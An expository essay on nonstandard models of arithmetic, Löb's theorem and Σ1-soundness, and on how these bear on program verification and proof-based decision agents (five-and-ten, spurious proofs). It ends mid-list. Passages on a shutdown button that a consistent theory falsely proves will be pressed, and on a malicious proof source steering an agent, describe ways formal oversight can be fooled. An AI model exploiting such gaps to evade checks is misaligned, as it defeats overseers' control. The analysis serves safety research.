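# Nonstandard models as a hidden failure mode in formal reasoning about AI agents

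## Nonstandard numbers and consistent theories that prove falsehoods

A nonstandard model of arithmetic is a structure that obeys the usual axioms for the natural numbers but contains, besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, numbers larger than all of these. Logicians have known since the 1930s that such structures exist and that no list of axioms of the usual kind can rule them out. They matter for AI because some proposed designs for AI agents, and many tools for checking software, rely on formal proof. An agent might hand its work to a successor once it has proved that the successor will do its job, and a verifier might approve a program on the same basis. Such a proof is only as reliable as its axioms, which can be free of contradiction and still imply that a program will finish when it actually runs forever. The mistake never leads to a contradiction, because the axioms have a nonstandard model in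 which the program does finish, after infinitely many steps.

### Axioms and models

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual list of axioms for the natural numbers. It opens with a few facts about zero, the successor operation (which takes each number to the next), addition and multiplication: zero is not a successor, numbers with the same successor are equal, x + 0 = x, and the like. Then comes induction. For every formula φ(x) in the language of arithmetic, PA has the axiom

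φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(x + 1)) → ∀x φ(x).

So if zero has the property that φ defines, and the property passes from each number to the next, then every number has it. There are infinitely many formulas and therefore infinitely many axioms, but a machine can still check whether a given sentence is an axiom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes. PA is a first-order theory, so "every" and "some" range over numbers, not sets of numbers. Induction therefore covers only properties that some formula defines, which allows models of PA to contain infinite numbers.

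A model of PA is any collection of objects, with a zero, a successor operation, an addition and a multiplication, in which all the axioms are true. The standard model, N, consists of the ordinary natural numbers. By Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930, a sentence can be proved from first-order axioms exactly when it is true in every model of those axioms. It follows that every consistent first-order theory, meaning one that proves no contradiction, has a model.

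A second consequence is the compactness theorem. If every finite part of an infinite list of axioms has a model, then the whole list has one. If the whole list had no model, it would prove a contradiction. Because proofs are finite, that proof would use only finitely many of the axioms, and those few would have no model either.

The compactness theorem shows that PA has a nonstandard model. The proof adds a new constant c to the language of PA, along with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, and so on. Any finite part of this theory contains only finitely many of the new axioms. If the largest of them is c > k, the ordinary numbers satisfy that part with c interpreted as k + 1. Every finite part therefore has a model, and by compactness so does the whole theory. In that model, all of PA is true and c is larger than every ordinary number. The same argument works if we start with every true sentence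 of arithmetic instead of PA, so adding more of these sentences as axioms does not rule out such models.

Thoralf Skolem was the first to construct a nonstandard model of arithmetic. Gaifman (2004), in *Non-Standard Models in a Broader Perspective*, recounts how Skolem's papers of 1933 and 1934 built a structure that differs from N but agrees with it on every arithmetical sentence. Skolem took this as proof that formal axioms cannot uniquely characterize the number sequence. An easier and shorter proof by compactness had been available since 1930, but Gödel reviewed both papers without mentioning it, which Feferman (1997), in *non-standard models*, calls extraordinary. The version of the proof that adds a new constant appears in *Completeness in the Theory of Types* (Henkin, 1950).

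### The shape of a nonstandard model

PA proves that every number except zero has a predecessor, so below c are c − 1, c − 2 and so on. None of these is an ordinary number, because c would then be ordinary too. Above c are c + 1, c + 2 and so on, so c belongs to a chain that is endless in both directions, like the integers.

A model with one infinite chain must have others. The number c + c is greater than c + n for every ordinary n, so it is in a higher chain. Either c or c + 1 is even, and half of it is in a lower chain that is still above all the ordinary numbers. There is therefore no highest or lowest infinite chain. Between any two chains there is a third, which contains the midpoint of a number from each (rounded if necessary). For a countable model, these facts determine the order. The ordinary numbers come first, followed by infinitely many chains. Each chain is ordered like the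 integers, and the chains themselves are ordered like the rational numbers. Henkin states the result in the last paragraph of the 1950 paper, and Enayat (2003), in *Order-type of nonstandard models*, knows of no earlier analysis. Hazen (2003), in *Order type of denumerable nonstandard models*, recommends the proof for undergraduates.

No formula is true of all the ordinary numbers and false of all the infinite ones, so we cannot use one as an axiom to rule out the infinite numbers. Such a formula would be true of 0, and true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, so by induction it would be true of every number, including the infinite ones. A stronger result, called overspill, is that in a nonstandard model, a formula that is true of infinitely many ordinary numbers is also true of some infinite ones. Baez and Weiss conclude in *A Conversation about Nonstandard Models of Peano Arithmetic* that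 if the supposedly standard numbers were themselves nonstandard, nobody could identify the nonstandard ones among them.

Second-order logic can replace the induction scheme with a single axiom about all sets of numbers. Since the ordinary numbers form a set, that axiom excludes everything else. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, a dialogue that introduces these ideas to lay readers, presents this as the remedy. The remedy is weaker for a machine that searches for proofs, because no mechanical system of rules yields all the consequences of second-order axioms. The machine must work with a fixed set of rules that yields only some of them. Henkin proved that the usual rules have models in which "all sets" does not cover every set. The set of exactly the ordinary numbers can be among the missing ones, in which case the axiom no longer excludes infinite numbers.

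Baez suspects that the idea of "the" standard model is more nebulous than most mathematicians think. Weiss replies that formulas and proofs involve finite strings of any length, so anyone who accepts those notions as clear has already accepted the natural numbers. Weiss seems right, at least for present purposes, because the claim that a program never halts is about steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would have no definite meaning without them.

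### Proofs as numbers

Arithmetic can express facts about proofs because symbols, formulas and whole proofs can be coded as numbers. One method codes a list of numbers by using them as exponents of successive primes. The list 2, 1, 3 becomes 2² × 3¹ × 5³ = 1500, and factoring 1500 recovers the list. If each symbol has a number, a formula is a list of numbers, which this method turns into a single number. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can be coded the same way.

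Whether the number n codes a proof of a given sentence φ, from the axioms of a theory T, is a matter of mechanical checking. An arithmetical formula, usually written Prf(x, y), expresses it. PA handles every ordinary case correctly: when n codes a proof of φ, PA proves the corresponding instance of Prf, and when n does not, PA refutes it. From Prf logicians build the provability statement □φ, "there is a number that codes a proof of φ", and the consistency statement Con(T), "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T". (Whether Con(T) is the right way to formalize consistency is a matter of dispute.)

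The phrase "there is a number" causes the problem in nonstandard models, because □φ can be true in such a model even when the only numbers that satisfy the formula Prf are infinite. Decoded inside the model, such a number p is a list with a first line and a last line, and every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. But the list has infinitely many lines, so a reader who started at the last line and went back one line at a time would never reach the first. The list is not a proof in the ordinary sense and establishes nothing about φ, but no formula of arithmetic can distinguish it from a real proof by its length.

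### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 rest on the diagonal lemma: for any formula A(x), there is a sentence D such that T proves that D is true if and only if A is true of the code of D. Applied to "x is not provable", the lemma gives a sentence G that T proves equivalent to ¬□G. A consistent T that contains enough arithmetic cannot prove G. If it did, T could verify the proof and so prove □G. Since T proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G, it would then prove ¬G as well, which contradicts its consistency.

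The second theorem is that such a T cannot prove Con(T) either. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* derives it from three properties of provability, which PA and all stronger systems in common use have:

- P1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- P2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- P3: T proves □A → □□A.

With these, we can carry out the argument about G within T. A proof of G would give proofs of both □G (by P3) and ¬□G (since G implies it), and hence of 0 = 1. So T proves that if Con(T) is true, then G is not provable, and therefore G is true. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which it cannot.

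In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether the opposite kind of sentence, one equivalent to its own provability, is provable. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that it is, and also proved a more general result suggested by a referee: for any sentence A, if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. The short derivation begins with a sentence S, given by the diagonal lemma, that T proves equivalent to □S → A.

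1. T proves S → (□S → A), so by P1 and P2 it proves □S → (□□S → □A).
2. By P3 it proves □S → □□S, and hence □S → □A.
3. By assumption it proves □A → A, and hence □S → A.
4. But □S → A is equivalent to S. So T proves S, and by P1 it proves □S.
5. From □S and step 3, T proves A.

Löb also presents the argument as a paradox in plain English. Take any sentence A, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If B is true, then A is true. That is what B claims, so B is true, and therefore A is true. The formal proof replaces "true" with "provable", which turns the absurd conclusion that every sentence is true into a theorem with a condition, that A is provable if the system proves "If A is provable, then A."

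By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves A, then A" only when T also proves A itself. No consistent theory of this kind can therefore prove the whole soundness schema (the list of all such sentences) about itself, even though accepting those sentences seems like the least that relying on T requires. Gödel's second theorem is the case where A is 0 = 1, since "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to Con(T).

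### A consistent theory with a false theorem

PA does not prove Con(PA), so adding ¬Con(PA) to PA gives a consistent theory, which we call T*. The added axiom is "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". *The Unprovability of Consistency* includes an exercise on this theory.

T* is consistent. If it proved a contradiction, then PA alone would refute the extra axiom, which means that PA would prove Con(PA), and Gödel's second theorem forbids that. (PA itself is consistent, because N is a model of it.)

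The extra axiom is false. Because PA is consistent, no ordinary number codes a proof of 0 = 1. For each ordinary number, a calculation shows that it does not code such a proof, and PA can reproduce that calculation. So T* proves "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1", but it also proves "0 does not", "1 does not", "2 does not", and so on for every ordinary number. Such a theory is called ω-inconsistent. This is not an outright contradiction, because deriving one from these theorems would require infinitely many of them, and a proof can use only finitely many.

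T* has a model by the completeness theorem, and some number p in that model satisfies the extra axiom. T* refutes this for 0, 1, 2 and each other ordinary number, so p is infinite and the model is nonstandard. The same is true of every other model of T*. Alfred Tarski and Gödel were the first to investigate ω-inconsistent theories like T*, and Henkin pointed out that every model of such a theory contains more than the natural numbers.

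Consider a program that checks whether each of 0, 1, 2 and so on codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and halts if it finds one. The program never halts, but T* proves that it does. Watching the program will not reveal the error, because for each ordinary n, T* also proves, correctly, that the program is still running after n steps. Every prediction that anyone could test by watching it therefore comes true.

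T* has other false theorems. A contradiction implies every sentence, so T* proves "PA proves φ" for every sentence φ. An agent that reasoned in T* and approved any plan for which it could prove "PA proves that this plan is safe" would approve every plan. T* also contains the axioms of PA, so a proof of 0 = 1 in PA is also a proof of it in T*. T* therefore proves ¬Con(T*), even though T* is consistent.

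Probably nobody would adopt such an axiom in this form, but the same defect can arise without a sentence about proofs. *On Gödel’s “Much Weaker” Assumption* (2022) offers a more natural case. Take a weak theory of arithmetic, with induction only for simple formulas, and add the negation of induction for some complicated φ that the theory cannot settle. The result is consistent. It proves φ(0), and that if φ holds for a number, it holds for the next. It therefore proves φ(1), φ(2) and so on one at a time, but it also proves that φ fails for some number.

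### Grades between consistent and sound

A sentence is Σ1 if it has the form "some number n passes a certain mechanical check". "This program halts" and □φ are both Σ1. Four conditions on theories that contain PA matter here, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | Condition | A theory that meets this one but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | It proves no contradiction | PA + ¬Con(PA) |
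| Σ1-sound (or 1-consistent) | Every Σ1 sentence it proves is true | PA + "PA proves some false Σ1 sentence" |
| ω-consistent | It never proves "some number has property F" while refuting F for each ordinary number | PA + K, with K as described below |
| Sound | All its arithmetical theorems are true in N | None: this is the top grade, and PA has it |

Each grade implies those above it in the table. A sound theory is ω-consistent because its theorems are all true in N, which contains only ordinary numbers. If the theory proves that some number has a property, then an ordinary number has it, and the theory cannot also prove that 0 lacks it, 1 lacks it and so on. An ω-consistent theory is Σ1-sound because if it proved a false sentence of the form "some n passes the check", it could also prove by calculation that 0 fails, 1 fails and so on, which would make it ω-inconsistent. A Σ1-sound theory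 is consistent because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including false Σ1 sentences.

None of the converse implications holds. T* is a counterexample to the first, and the solutions to the University of Oxford's *Gödel Incompleteness Theorems* course give PA + ¬G as another.

For the second gap, let T be the theory PA + "PA proves some false Σ1 sentence". T is Σ1-sound but ω-inconsistent. To show that it is Σ1-sound, suppose T proved a false Σ1 sentence τ. Then PA + ¬τ, which is a true theory, would prove that PA is Σ1-sound. It would also prove its own consistency, because a contradiction in PA + ¬τ would give a proof of τ in PA, and Σ1-soundness would then make τ true. Gödel's second theorem rules this out. T is ω-inconsistent because it proves that some number codes a PA proof of a false Σ1 sentence, yet refutes this for each ordinary n. If n does code a PA proof of a Σ1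 sentence, then PA proves that sentence, so T proves that it is true.

For the third gap, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence K that PA proves equivalent to "PA + K is ω-inconsistent". If K were true, PA + K would be sound, therefore ω-consistent, and K would be false. So K is false, which means that PA + K is ω-consistent. Yet PA + K proves K, because K is one of its axioms. K is a Σ3 sentence, with three alternating layers of "some" and "every" in front of a mechanical check. An ω-consistent theory cannot prove a false Σ2 sentence, which has two layers, by much the same argument as for Σ1. Proving that an ω-consistent theory can have a false Σ3 theorem is an exercise on a University of Oxford problem sheet.

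All models of PA + K are nonstandard, since K is false in N. So Henkin's observation works in only one direction. An ω-inconsistent theory has no standard model, but an ω-consistent theory may lack one too. Checking a theory for ω-consistency, if that were possible, would rule out false claims that programs halt, but not every falsehood. For extensions of PA that decide every sentence, however, ω-consistency does guarantee truth in N. The same University of Oxford sheet has students show that exactly one such extension is ω-consistent. It is the set of all truths about N, and no machine can list it.

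### Why no machine runs inside a nonstandard model

Stanley Tennenbaum showed in 1959 that a computer cannot do arithmetic with the nonstandard numbers that theories like T* describe, which rules out a computer for which the "halting" program would halt. Suppose the elements of a countable nonstandard model of PA are labelled 0, 1, 2 and so on, in any way. Then no program can take the labels of any two elements and return the label of their sum, and no program can do this for products either. The order relation can still be computable.

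The proof in Kaye's *Tennenbaum's Theorem* starts with two disjoint sets of ordinary numbers, A and B. Each has a program that lists its members, but no program can decide membership in any set that contains all of A and nothing of B. For example, A could be the numerical codes of programs that halt with output 0, and B the codes of those that halt with output 1. Suppose both listing programs run inside the nonstandard model. The two lists are disjoint at every ordinary stage, so by overspill they are still disjoint up to some infinite stage ζ. Let C be the set of ordinary numbers that appear on A's list before ζ. No program can decide membership in C, because C contains all of A and nothing of B.

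The model, however, contains a single element a that encodes C in its prime factors, so that the nth prime divides a exactly when n is in C. If a program could compute the model's addition, one could use it to decide whether n is in C. The procedure would search for an element y and a remainder r, smaller than the nth prime p, such that p copies of y plus r add up to a. The search always ends because division with remainder works in every model of PA, and n is in C exactly when r = 0. Since no program decides C, no program can compute the model's addition.

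Godziszewski and Hamkins (2017), in *Computable Quotient Presentations of Models of Arithmetic and Set Theory*, soften the requirement by allowing several labels for the same number. A machine can then add and multiply labels for a nonstandard model, much as one can write (c + 1) × (c + 2) without working anything out. But it cannot tell when two labels stand for the same number, so the difficulty moves from arithmetic to equality. Godziszewski and Hamkins prove that no program can even list all the pairs of labels that stand for the same number.

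Computers therefore run in ordinary time, through steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, whatever theory anyone uses to reason about them. The search for a proof of 0 = 1 runs forever on any real machine, including one controlled by an agent that reasons in T*. It never reaches the infinite step at which it halts according to T*. The harm comes when an agent or a verifier treats the theorem that the search halts as a fact and acts on it.

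## Which proved claims about a program can be false

Whether a false axiom can lead to a false theorem about a program depends on the theorem's logical form, that is, on how many layers of "every" and "some" stand in front of a condition that a machine can check. For example, T*, the theory PA + ¬Con(PA) described above, wrongly proves that a certain search halts, but whenever it proves that a program never does something, that claim is true.

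### Four kinds of claim

We number a program's steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. We can check whether the program does X at step n by running it up to step n. "It never does X" is therefore a Π1 sentence: for every n, the program does not do X at step n. "It eventually does Y" is Σ1: for some n, the program does Y at step n. "It answers every request" is Π2: for every n there is an m such that, if a request arrives at step n, the program answers it at step m. "From some time on it always does Z" is Σ2: there is an n such that for every later m, the program does Z at step m.

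Let T be a theory that contains PA. Suppose T proves that the program never does X, but in fact the program does X at step n. T can reproduce any finite calculation, including the program's first n steps, so it also proves that the program does X at step n, which makes T inconsistent. If T is consistent, it therefore proves no false claim of this kind, even if some of its axioms are false. The argument uses so little arithmetic that it also works for theories much weaker than PA.

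T can be consistent and still prove that a program eventually does Y when it never does, because no finite calculation refutes that false claim. Σ1-soundness rules this out by definition, since it means that T proves no false sentence of the form "some n passes the check". It is also necessary. If T proves a false sentence of that form, take the program that checks 0, 1, 2 and so on and stops at the first success. T proves that this program stops, but it runs forever.

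Σ1-soundness also guarantees that "it answers every request" is true if T proves it. From this claim, T can prove the single case "if a request arrives at step n, the program answers it at some step m" for each ordinary n. Each case is a Σ1 sentence, so it is true if T is Σ1-sound. Requests to a real machine arrive only at ordinary steps, so these cases cover every request.

A Σ1-sound theory can still prove a false claim of the form "from some time on it always does Z". For example, a program could go through all the PA proofs of Σ1 sentences. For each sentence, it turns on a red light and searches for a number that makes the sentence true. When it finds one, it turns the light green for one step and moves on to the next proof. PA is sound, so every search succeeds and the light turns green infinitely often. The theory PA + "PA proves some false Σ1 sentence" is Σ1-sound, but it proves that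 the program gets stuck on a false sentence and that from some time on the light is always red.

The general pattern appears in Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. They call a theory n-consistent if it is consistent with each true Πn sentence, and they record that this is equivalent both to Σn-soundness and to Πn+1-soundness. For n = 1, that puts "eventually" and "every request" on the same level. For n = 2, it gives the condition for the red light: a theory that proves a false Σ2 sentence contradicts the negation of that sentence, which is a true Π2 sentence. (The ω-consistent theories of the last section all meet this condition.)

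| Claim | Form | What T must be, to prove no false claim of this form |
|---|---|---|
| It never does X | Π1 | Consistent |
| It eventually does Y | Σ1 | Σ1-sound |
| It answers every request | Π2 | Σ1-sound |
| From some time on it always does Z | Σ2 | Σ2-sound |

Adding a deadline to a claim can move it up the table. "It answers every request within 1000 steps" is Π1, because a machine can check each case by running the program for another 1000 steps. If a consistent theory proves this claim, the claim is true. But someone has to find a deadline that the program meets and prove that it does.

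Claims that sound similar can also differ in logical form. "It never deletes this file" is Π1. "It never starts a process that fails to finish" is Π2, because it means that for every n, if the program starts a process at step n, then the process finishes at some step m. Unlike a deletion, a failure to finish can't be observed at any single step. A consistent theory can prove this Π2 claim when it is false, and the same is true of the claim that an agent never builds a successor that fails to complete its task.

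### A shutdown button that nobody should wait for

Suppose the program from the last section, which searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, presses a shutdown button just before it halts. T* proves that the program eventually presses the button, but it never does. An overseer who trusted T* might leave a dangerous system running because they believed it would shut itself down. As before, watching the program would not expose the mistake. T* also proves false Π2 theorems about programs that use this search. If a server runs the search before it answers each request, T* proves that the server answers every request, although it never answers any.

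The overseer could require a proved deadline. This would stop the false assurance, because for any particular number N, T* proves that the program does not press the button before step N. It would also stop some true assurances. If a program halts at step N, then PA proves that it halts by then, but there may be no quicker way to find N than to run the program.

PA itself does not prove that the program presses the button, because PA is sound. It also does not prove that the program never presses the button, because that would amount to proving Con(PA). Stronger theories such as ZFC do prove that the program never presses it, and because this claim is Π1, it is true as long as those theories are consistent.

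### Hoare's rules and Cook's theorem

Program verification began with claims of the safe kind. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before the program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. Its central rule is that if the body of a loop preserves P whenever the loop's condition B is true, then P is still true and B is false when the loop ends. Such a P is now called an invariant.

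Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q, so when the loop ends, this equation holds and r is less than y. If y is 0, the loop never ends, but the theorem remains true because it describes only the results of runs that finish. Hoare considers it a deficiency that the rules "give no basis for a proof that a program successfully terminates". This limit also helps protect the rules from proving false claims, because P{Q}R is a Π1 sentence if a machine can check P and R.

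The rules rely on a separate theory of arithmetic for facts such as "if this invariant holds and B is false, then R holds". In *Soundness and completeness of an axiom system for program verification*, Cook (1978) asked whether the rules can prove every true statement P{A}Q about a program A. They cannot do so with any ordinary list of axioms for arithmetic. The statement true{A}false means that A never halts, whatever values it starts with. If every true statement of this form were provable, a machine could list the programs that never halt by listing proofs, and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

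Cook then separated the rules about programs from the arithmetic. Suppose we may use every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, although no machine can list them all. Suppose also that for each condition P and program A, the language has a formula for the set of final states that A can reach from states where P is true. (The language of arithmetic does, because whole runs can be coded as numbers.) Then Hoare's rules prove every true P{A}Q. This result is called relative completeness, and it means that any failure to prove a true P{A}Q is due to the arithmetic.

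The proof must supply an invariant for every loop. Cook's invariant is the condition that the variables can reach their current values from a state where P is true after finitely many passes through the loop. In arithmetic, this becomes "there is a number of passes such that...", and in a nonstandard model that number can be infinite.

### Programs that halt after infinitely many steps

The Budapest logicians Andréka, Németi and Sain built a theory of programs around such runs. In *A complete logic for reasoning about programs via nonstandard model theory I* (1982), they sought a logic in which every valid statement had a proof and a machine could check every proof. This is impossible if "halts" means "halts after finitely many steps", and other researchers had resorted to infinitely long proofs. A summary by Andréka and Németi in *Abstracts for publications in nonstandard dynamic logic*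 gives the stronger result that any decidable set of correctness statements that includes all those a reasonable system must prove also includes some invalid ones. The group's solution was Henkin's for second-order logic, which was to admit more models until the valid statements were exactly the provable ones.

In the logic of Andréka and colleagues, a model has a collection of times, a collection of data values, and a collection of histories, each of which gives the content of a register at every time. The times can form a nonstandard model of PA instead of being 0, 1, 2 and so on. A run of a program is a set of histories in which the program's commands always take the state at time b to the state at time b + 1. The program halts if it reaches its final command at some time b, which may be infinite. They prove that this logic has a strongly complete system of checkable proofs, meaning that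 a statement is provable from a set of axioms exactly when it is true in all models of those axioms. The proof translates statements about programs into ordinary first-order logic and then applies Gödel's completeness theorem.

*A complete logic for reasoning about programs via nonstandard model theory II* (Andréka, Németi and Sain, 1982) applies the logic to a program that subtracts 1 from x until x is 0. A few axioms, including induction for the data, are enough to prove in this logic that the program halts for every x. It halts if x is 0. If it halts when started from a, it also halts when started from a + 1, because that run only has a few extra steps at the beginning. By induction, it halts from every x, including any infinite x in the model, though from an infinite x it takes infinitely long. If time is only 0, 1, 2 and so on, the same axioms do not imply that the program halts, because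 the data may still include an infinite x, which finitely many subtractions cannot reduce to 0.

The logic is still reliable for real machines if its axioms are true of ordinary numbers and ordinary time. Ordinary runs are among those it covers, so a program that provably halts under such axioms does halt. But if ¬Con(PA) is one of the axioms about time, every model contains infinite time values, and a program that provably halts may halt only at one of them.

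The logic also made it possible to say exactly what Hoare's rules can prove from a theory like PA, which does not contain all truths. Cook's theorem had left this open. According to Andréka, Németi and Sain, in *A characterization of Floyd-provable programs* (1981), the rules prove a correctness statement from a theory T that contains PA exactly when the statement holds for every "continuous" run in every model of T. (Hoare's rules are based on a method devised by Robert Floyd.) A run is continuous if it obeys induction over time, meaning that any property of the registers that holds at time 0 and always passes from one time to the next holds at all times, including infinite ones.

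One direction of the proof is short. An invariant holds at the start and each step preserves it, so in a continuous run it holds whenever the program halts, even at an infinite time. For the other direction, the invariant is that some number codes a partial run leading to the current state, much as in Cook's proof.

Németi's *Nonstandard runs of Floyd-provable programs* draws such runs. One of the programs copies a number y by counting one register up from 0 and another down from y. It halts when the second register reaches 0, when the first should equal y. Németi uses a very weak theory that has only zero, successor and predecessor, and a model that consists of the ordinary numbers and a single chain of infinite numbers. Suppose y is an infinite number c. For each ordinary number n, the registers contain n and c − n at time n, and c − n + 1 and n at the infinite time c − n. Each step follows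 the program, since no single step leads from an ordinary time to an infinite one. But when the second register reaches 0, the first contains c + 1 instead of the correct answer, c.

Németi proves that this run is continuous, because no formula in such a limited language can detect the slip. Hoare's rules therefore cannot prove the program correct from that theory, even though the program copies every ordinary number correctly. If the language also has addition, the invariant "the two registers add up to y" gives an easy proof and rules out the faulty run.

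Adding arithmetic does not always make a true statement provable. The button program never halts, so true{A}false is true of it. But in a model of T* the program has a continuous run that halts, so Hoare's rules cannot prove the statement from PA. Andréka and colleagues report a general theorem by Gordon Plotkin and Németi. If a theory contains the Peano axioms, a machine can list its axioms, and set theory proves it consistent, then there is a correctness statement that set theory proves true for all ordinary runs but that Hoare's rules cannot prove from the theory. Nonstandard runs can therefore make true statements unprovable, but anything Hoare's rules prove from a sound theory is still true.

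### A program with any output you like

W. Hugh Woodin found the most striking example of a program that behaves differently in different models. Hamkins and Woodin (2017), in *The universal finite set*, describe it as a program whose output can be any finite set at all in the right model of arithmetic. A precise statement and a simpler proof are in Hamkins (2018), in *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm*. For PA, the theorem says that there is a single program e with these properties:

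1. PA proves that e prints only finitely many numbers.
2. In the standard model, e prints nothing.
3. For every finite list s of ordinary numbers, PA has a model in which e prints exactly s.
4. If e prints the list s in a model M, and t is any finite list in M that begins with s, then M has an end-extension in which e prints exactly t. An end-extension is a larger model of PA whose new numbers all come after the old ones. Here "finite" means finite according to M, so the lists may be infinitely long.

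The program e works in stages. At each stage it searches for a proof in PA of a sentence of the form "e does not print the list s at this stage and then stop succeeding", for some particular s. (A standard theorem of computability theory lets a program refer to its own code.) If it finds one, it prints s and goes on to the next stage. Each stage may use only a shorter initial part of the list of PA's axioms than the stage before, so the program can succeed only finitely many times.

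In the standard model, no stage succeeds. If any did, there would be a last successful stage, at which e found a proof that it would not print some list s and then stop succeeding. But e would then have done exactly that, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Since the first stage never succeeds, PA does not refute the sentence "e prints s at the first stage and then stops succeeding" for any list s. Each such sentence is therefore consistent with PA, so by the completeness theorem it is true in some model of PA. This gives the third property. The fourth follows from much the same argument inside M.

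The output of a real program does not depend on a choice of model. On any real computer, e prints nothing, however long it runs. The theorem shows how much PA leaves undecided about a completely specified program. For any number n, e never prints n, but PA cannot prove this, because e does print n in some model of PA. A verifier that relied on PA could not certify this harmless program as safe.

The consequences are worse for a theory with a false axiom. For any non-empty list s, PA + "e prints exactly s" is consistent and proves that e will print each number on the list. A consistent theory can therefore be wrong about the output of one fixed program in any way we choose. Even so, if one of these theories proves that a program never prints a given number, then the program never prints it. For example, the theory for the list 2, 5 proves that e never prints 7, which is true.

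Hamkins shows that e prints nothing in any model where the sentence "PA is Σ1-sound" is true, so adding that sentence to PA as an axiom gives a stronger theory that proves e prints nothing. But the theorem applies to every consistent extension of PA whose axioms a machine can list, so the stronger theory has its own universal program. *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension* (2022) gives versions of the theorem for programs that can consult an oracle for the halting problem or its harder analogues.

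## Agents that choose by proving what their actions lead to (2009–2019)

A proof-based agent is a program that chooses its actions by searching for theorems about them. The design comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 for situations where outcomes depend on how an agent makes decisions as well as on its physical actions. Newcomb's problem is the standard example. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will take the second box alone. If the agent is a program, the predictor can learn its choice by running a copy of it.

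Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, describes how this became a question about proofs. Dai's agent estimates the expected payoff of each policy on the assumption that its own algorithm follows that policy. Vladimir Slepnev made the idea precise for a world without chance. The world is a program U, which runs the agent A at least once and returns a payoff. The agent has the source code of both programs. For each action a, it looks for a number u such that PA proves

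A() = a → U() = u,

and it takes the action with the highest u.

In Newcomb's problem, let 1 stand for taking only the second box and 2 for taking both. From the code of U alone, PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 1000000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1000. An agent that finds these two proofs takes only the second box, without being told that the predictor runs a copy of it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, regard this as a bonus of proof search. A method based on causal diagrams would first need a way to recognize every instance of the agent in the world, even a copy written in another programming language.

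But the agent might find spurious proofs, which have nothing to do with how U treats the action. The agent is deterministic, so it takes only one action, and for every other action a the statement A() = a is false. A false statement implies everything, so A() = a → U() = u is then true for every u. If PA proves A() ≠ a, it also proves this implication for every u.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its payoff is the value of the bill it takes. An agent that reasons correctly from true axioms can still take the $5.

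Benson-Tilsen gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether PA proves a given sentence. No computer can have one, but Soares and Fallenstein accept the oracle because they want to define the best choice rather than write a practical program. For each bill, the agent asks about the possible payoffs one at a time and records the first one that PA proves it would get by taking that bill. Suppose it asks about a payoff of 5 first for the $5 bill, and a payoff of 0 first for the $10 bill.

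1. PA proves that taking the $5 leads to 5, so the agent records 5 for that bill.
2. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5. Then PA also proves that it does not take the $10, and therefore that taking the $10 leads to 0. The agent asks about 0 first, so it records 0 for the $10.
3. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5." By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the $5. PA is sound, so the agent really does.

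This failure does not involve nonstandard numbers. Even the sentence "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0" is true in N, because the agent does not take the $10, but its truth does not show what the $10 bill is worth.

Benson-Tilsen shows that, leaving ties aside, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it checks for the $10 bill is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it checks for the $5 bill. More generally, if we know only which actions and payoffs are possible, the only search orders that guarantee the best result are those that start, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any the agent could get.

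### A valid proof from a malicious source

Checking every line of a proof does not prevent the problem. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that receives its proof from a separate program, Q. If the proof is valid and shows that some action a leads to a payoff u, and that not taking a leads to at most u, the agent takes a. Otherwise it decides in some other way. Action 1 gives a payoff of 5, and any other action gives 10.

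Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1 it gets 5, and if it does not, it gets at most 5." Q searches for a proof of X and gives it to the agent. If X has a proof, Q finds it, and the agent accepts it, takes action 1 and gets 5. The first half of X is then true, and so is the second, because the agent takes no other action. So PA proves "if PA proves X, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent therefore receives a valid proof of a true sentence and loses 5 by acting on it.

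This can also happen by accident. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. The natural proof that action 2 is better is then long because it must follow that calculation, which the spurious proof for action 1 can ignore. A proof searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious one first. If the long calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the same agent may choose correctly while relying on a spurious proof.

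### The rule against provably excluded actions

Vladimir Nesov found a remedy, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) builds it into the following agent. The agent uses a theory T, such as PA.

1. Go through the actions in a fixed order. If T proves A() ≠ a for some action a, take a immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that T proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such u, give up.
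3. Take the action with the highest u.

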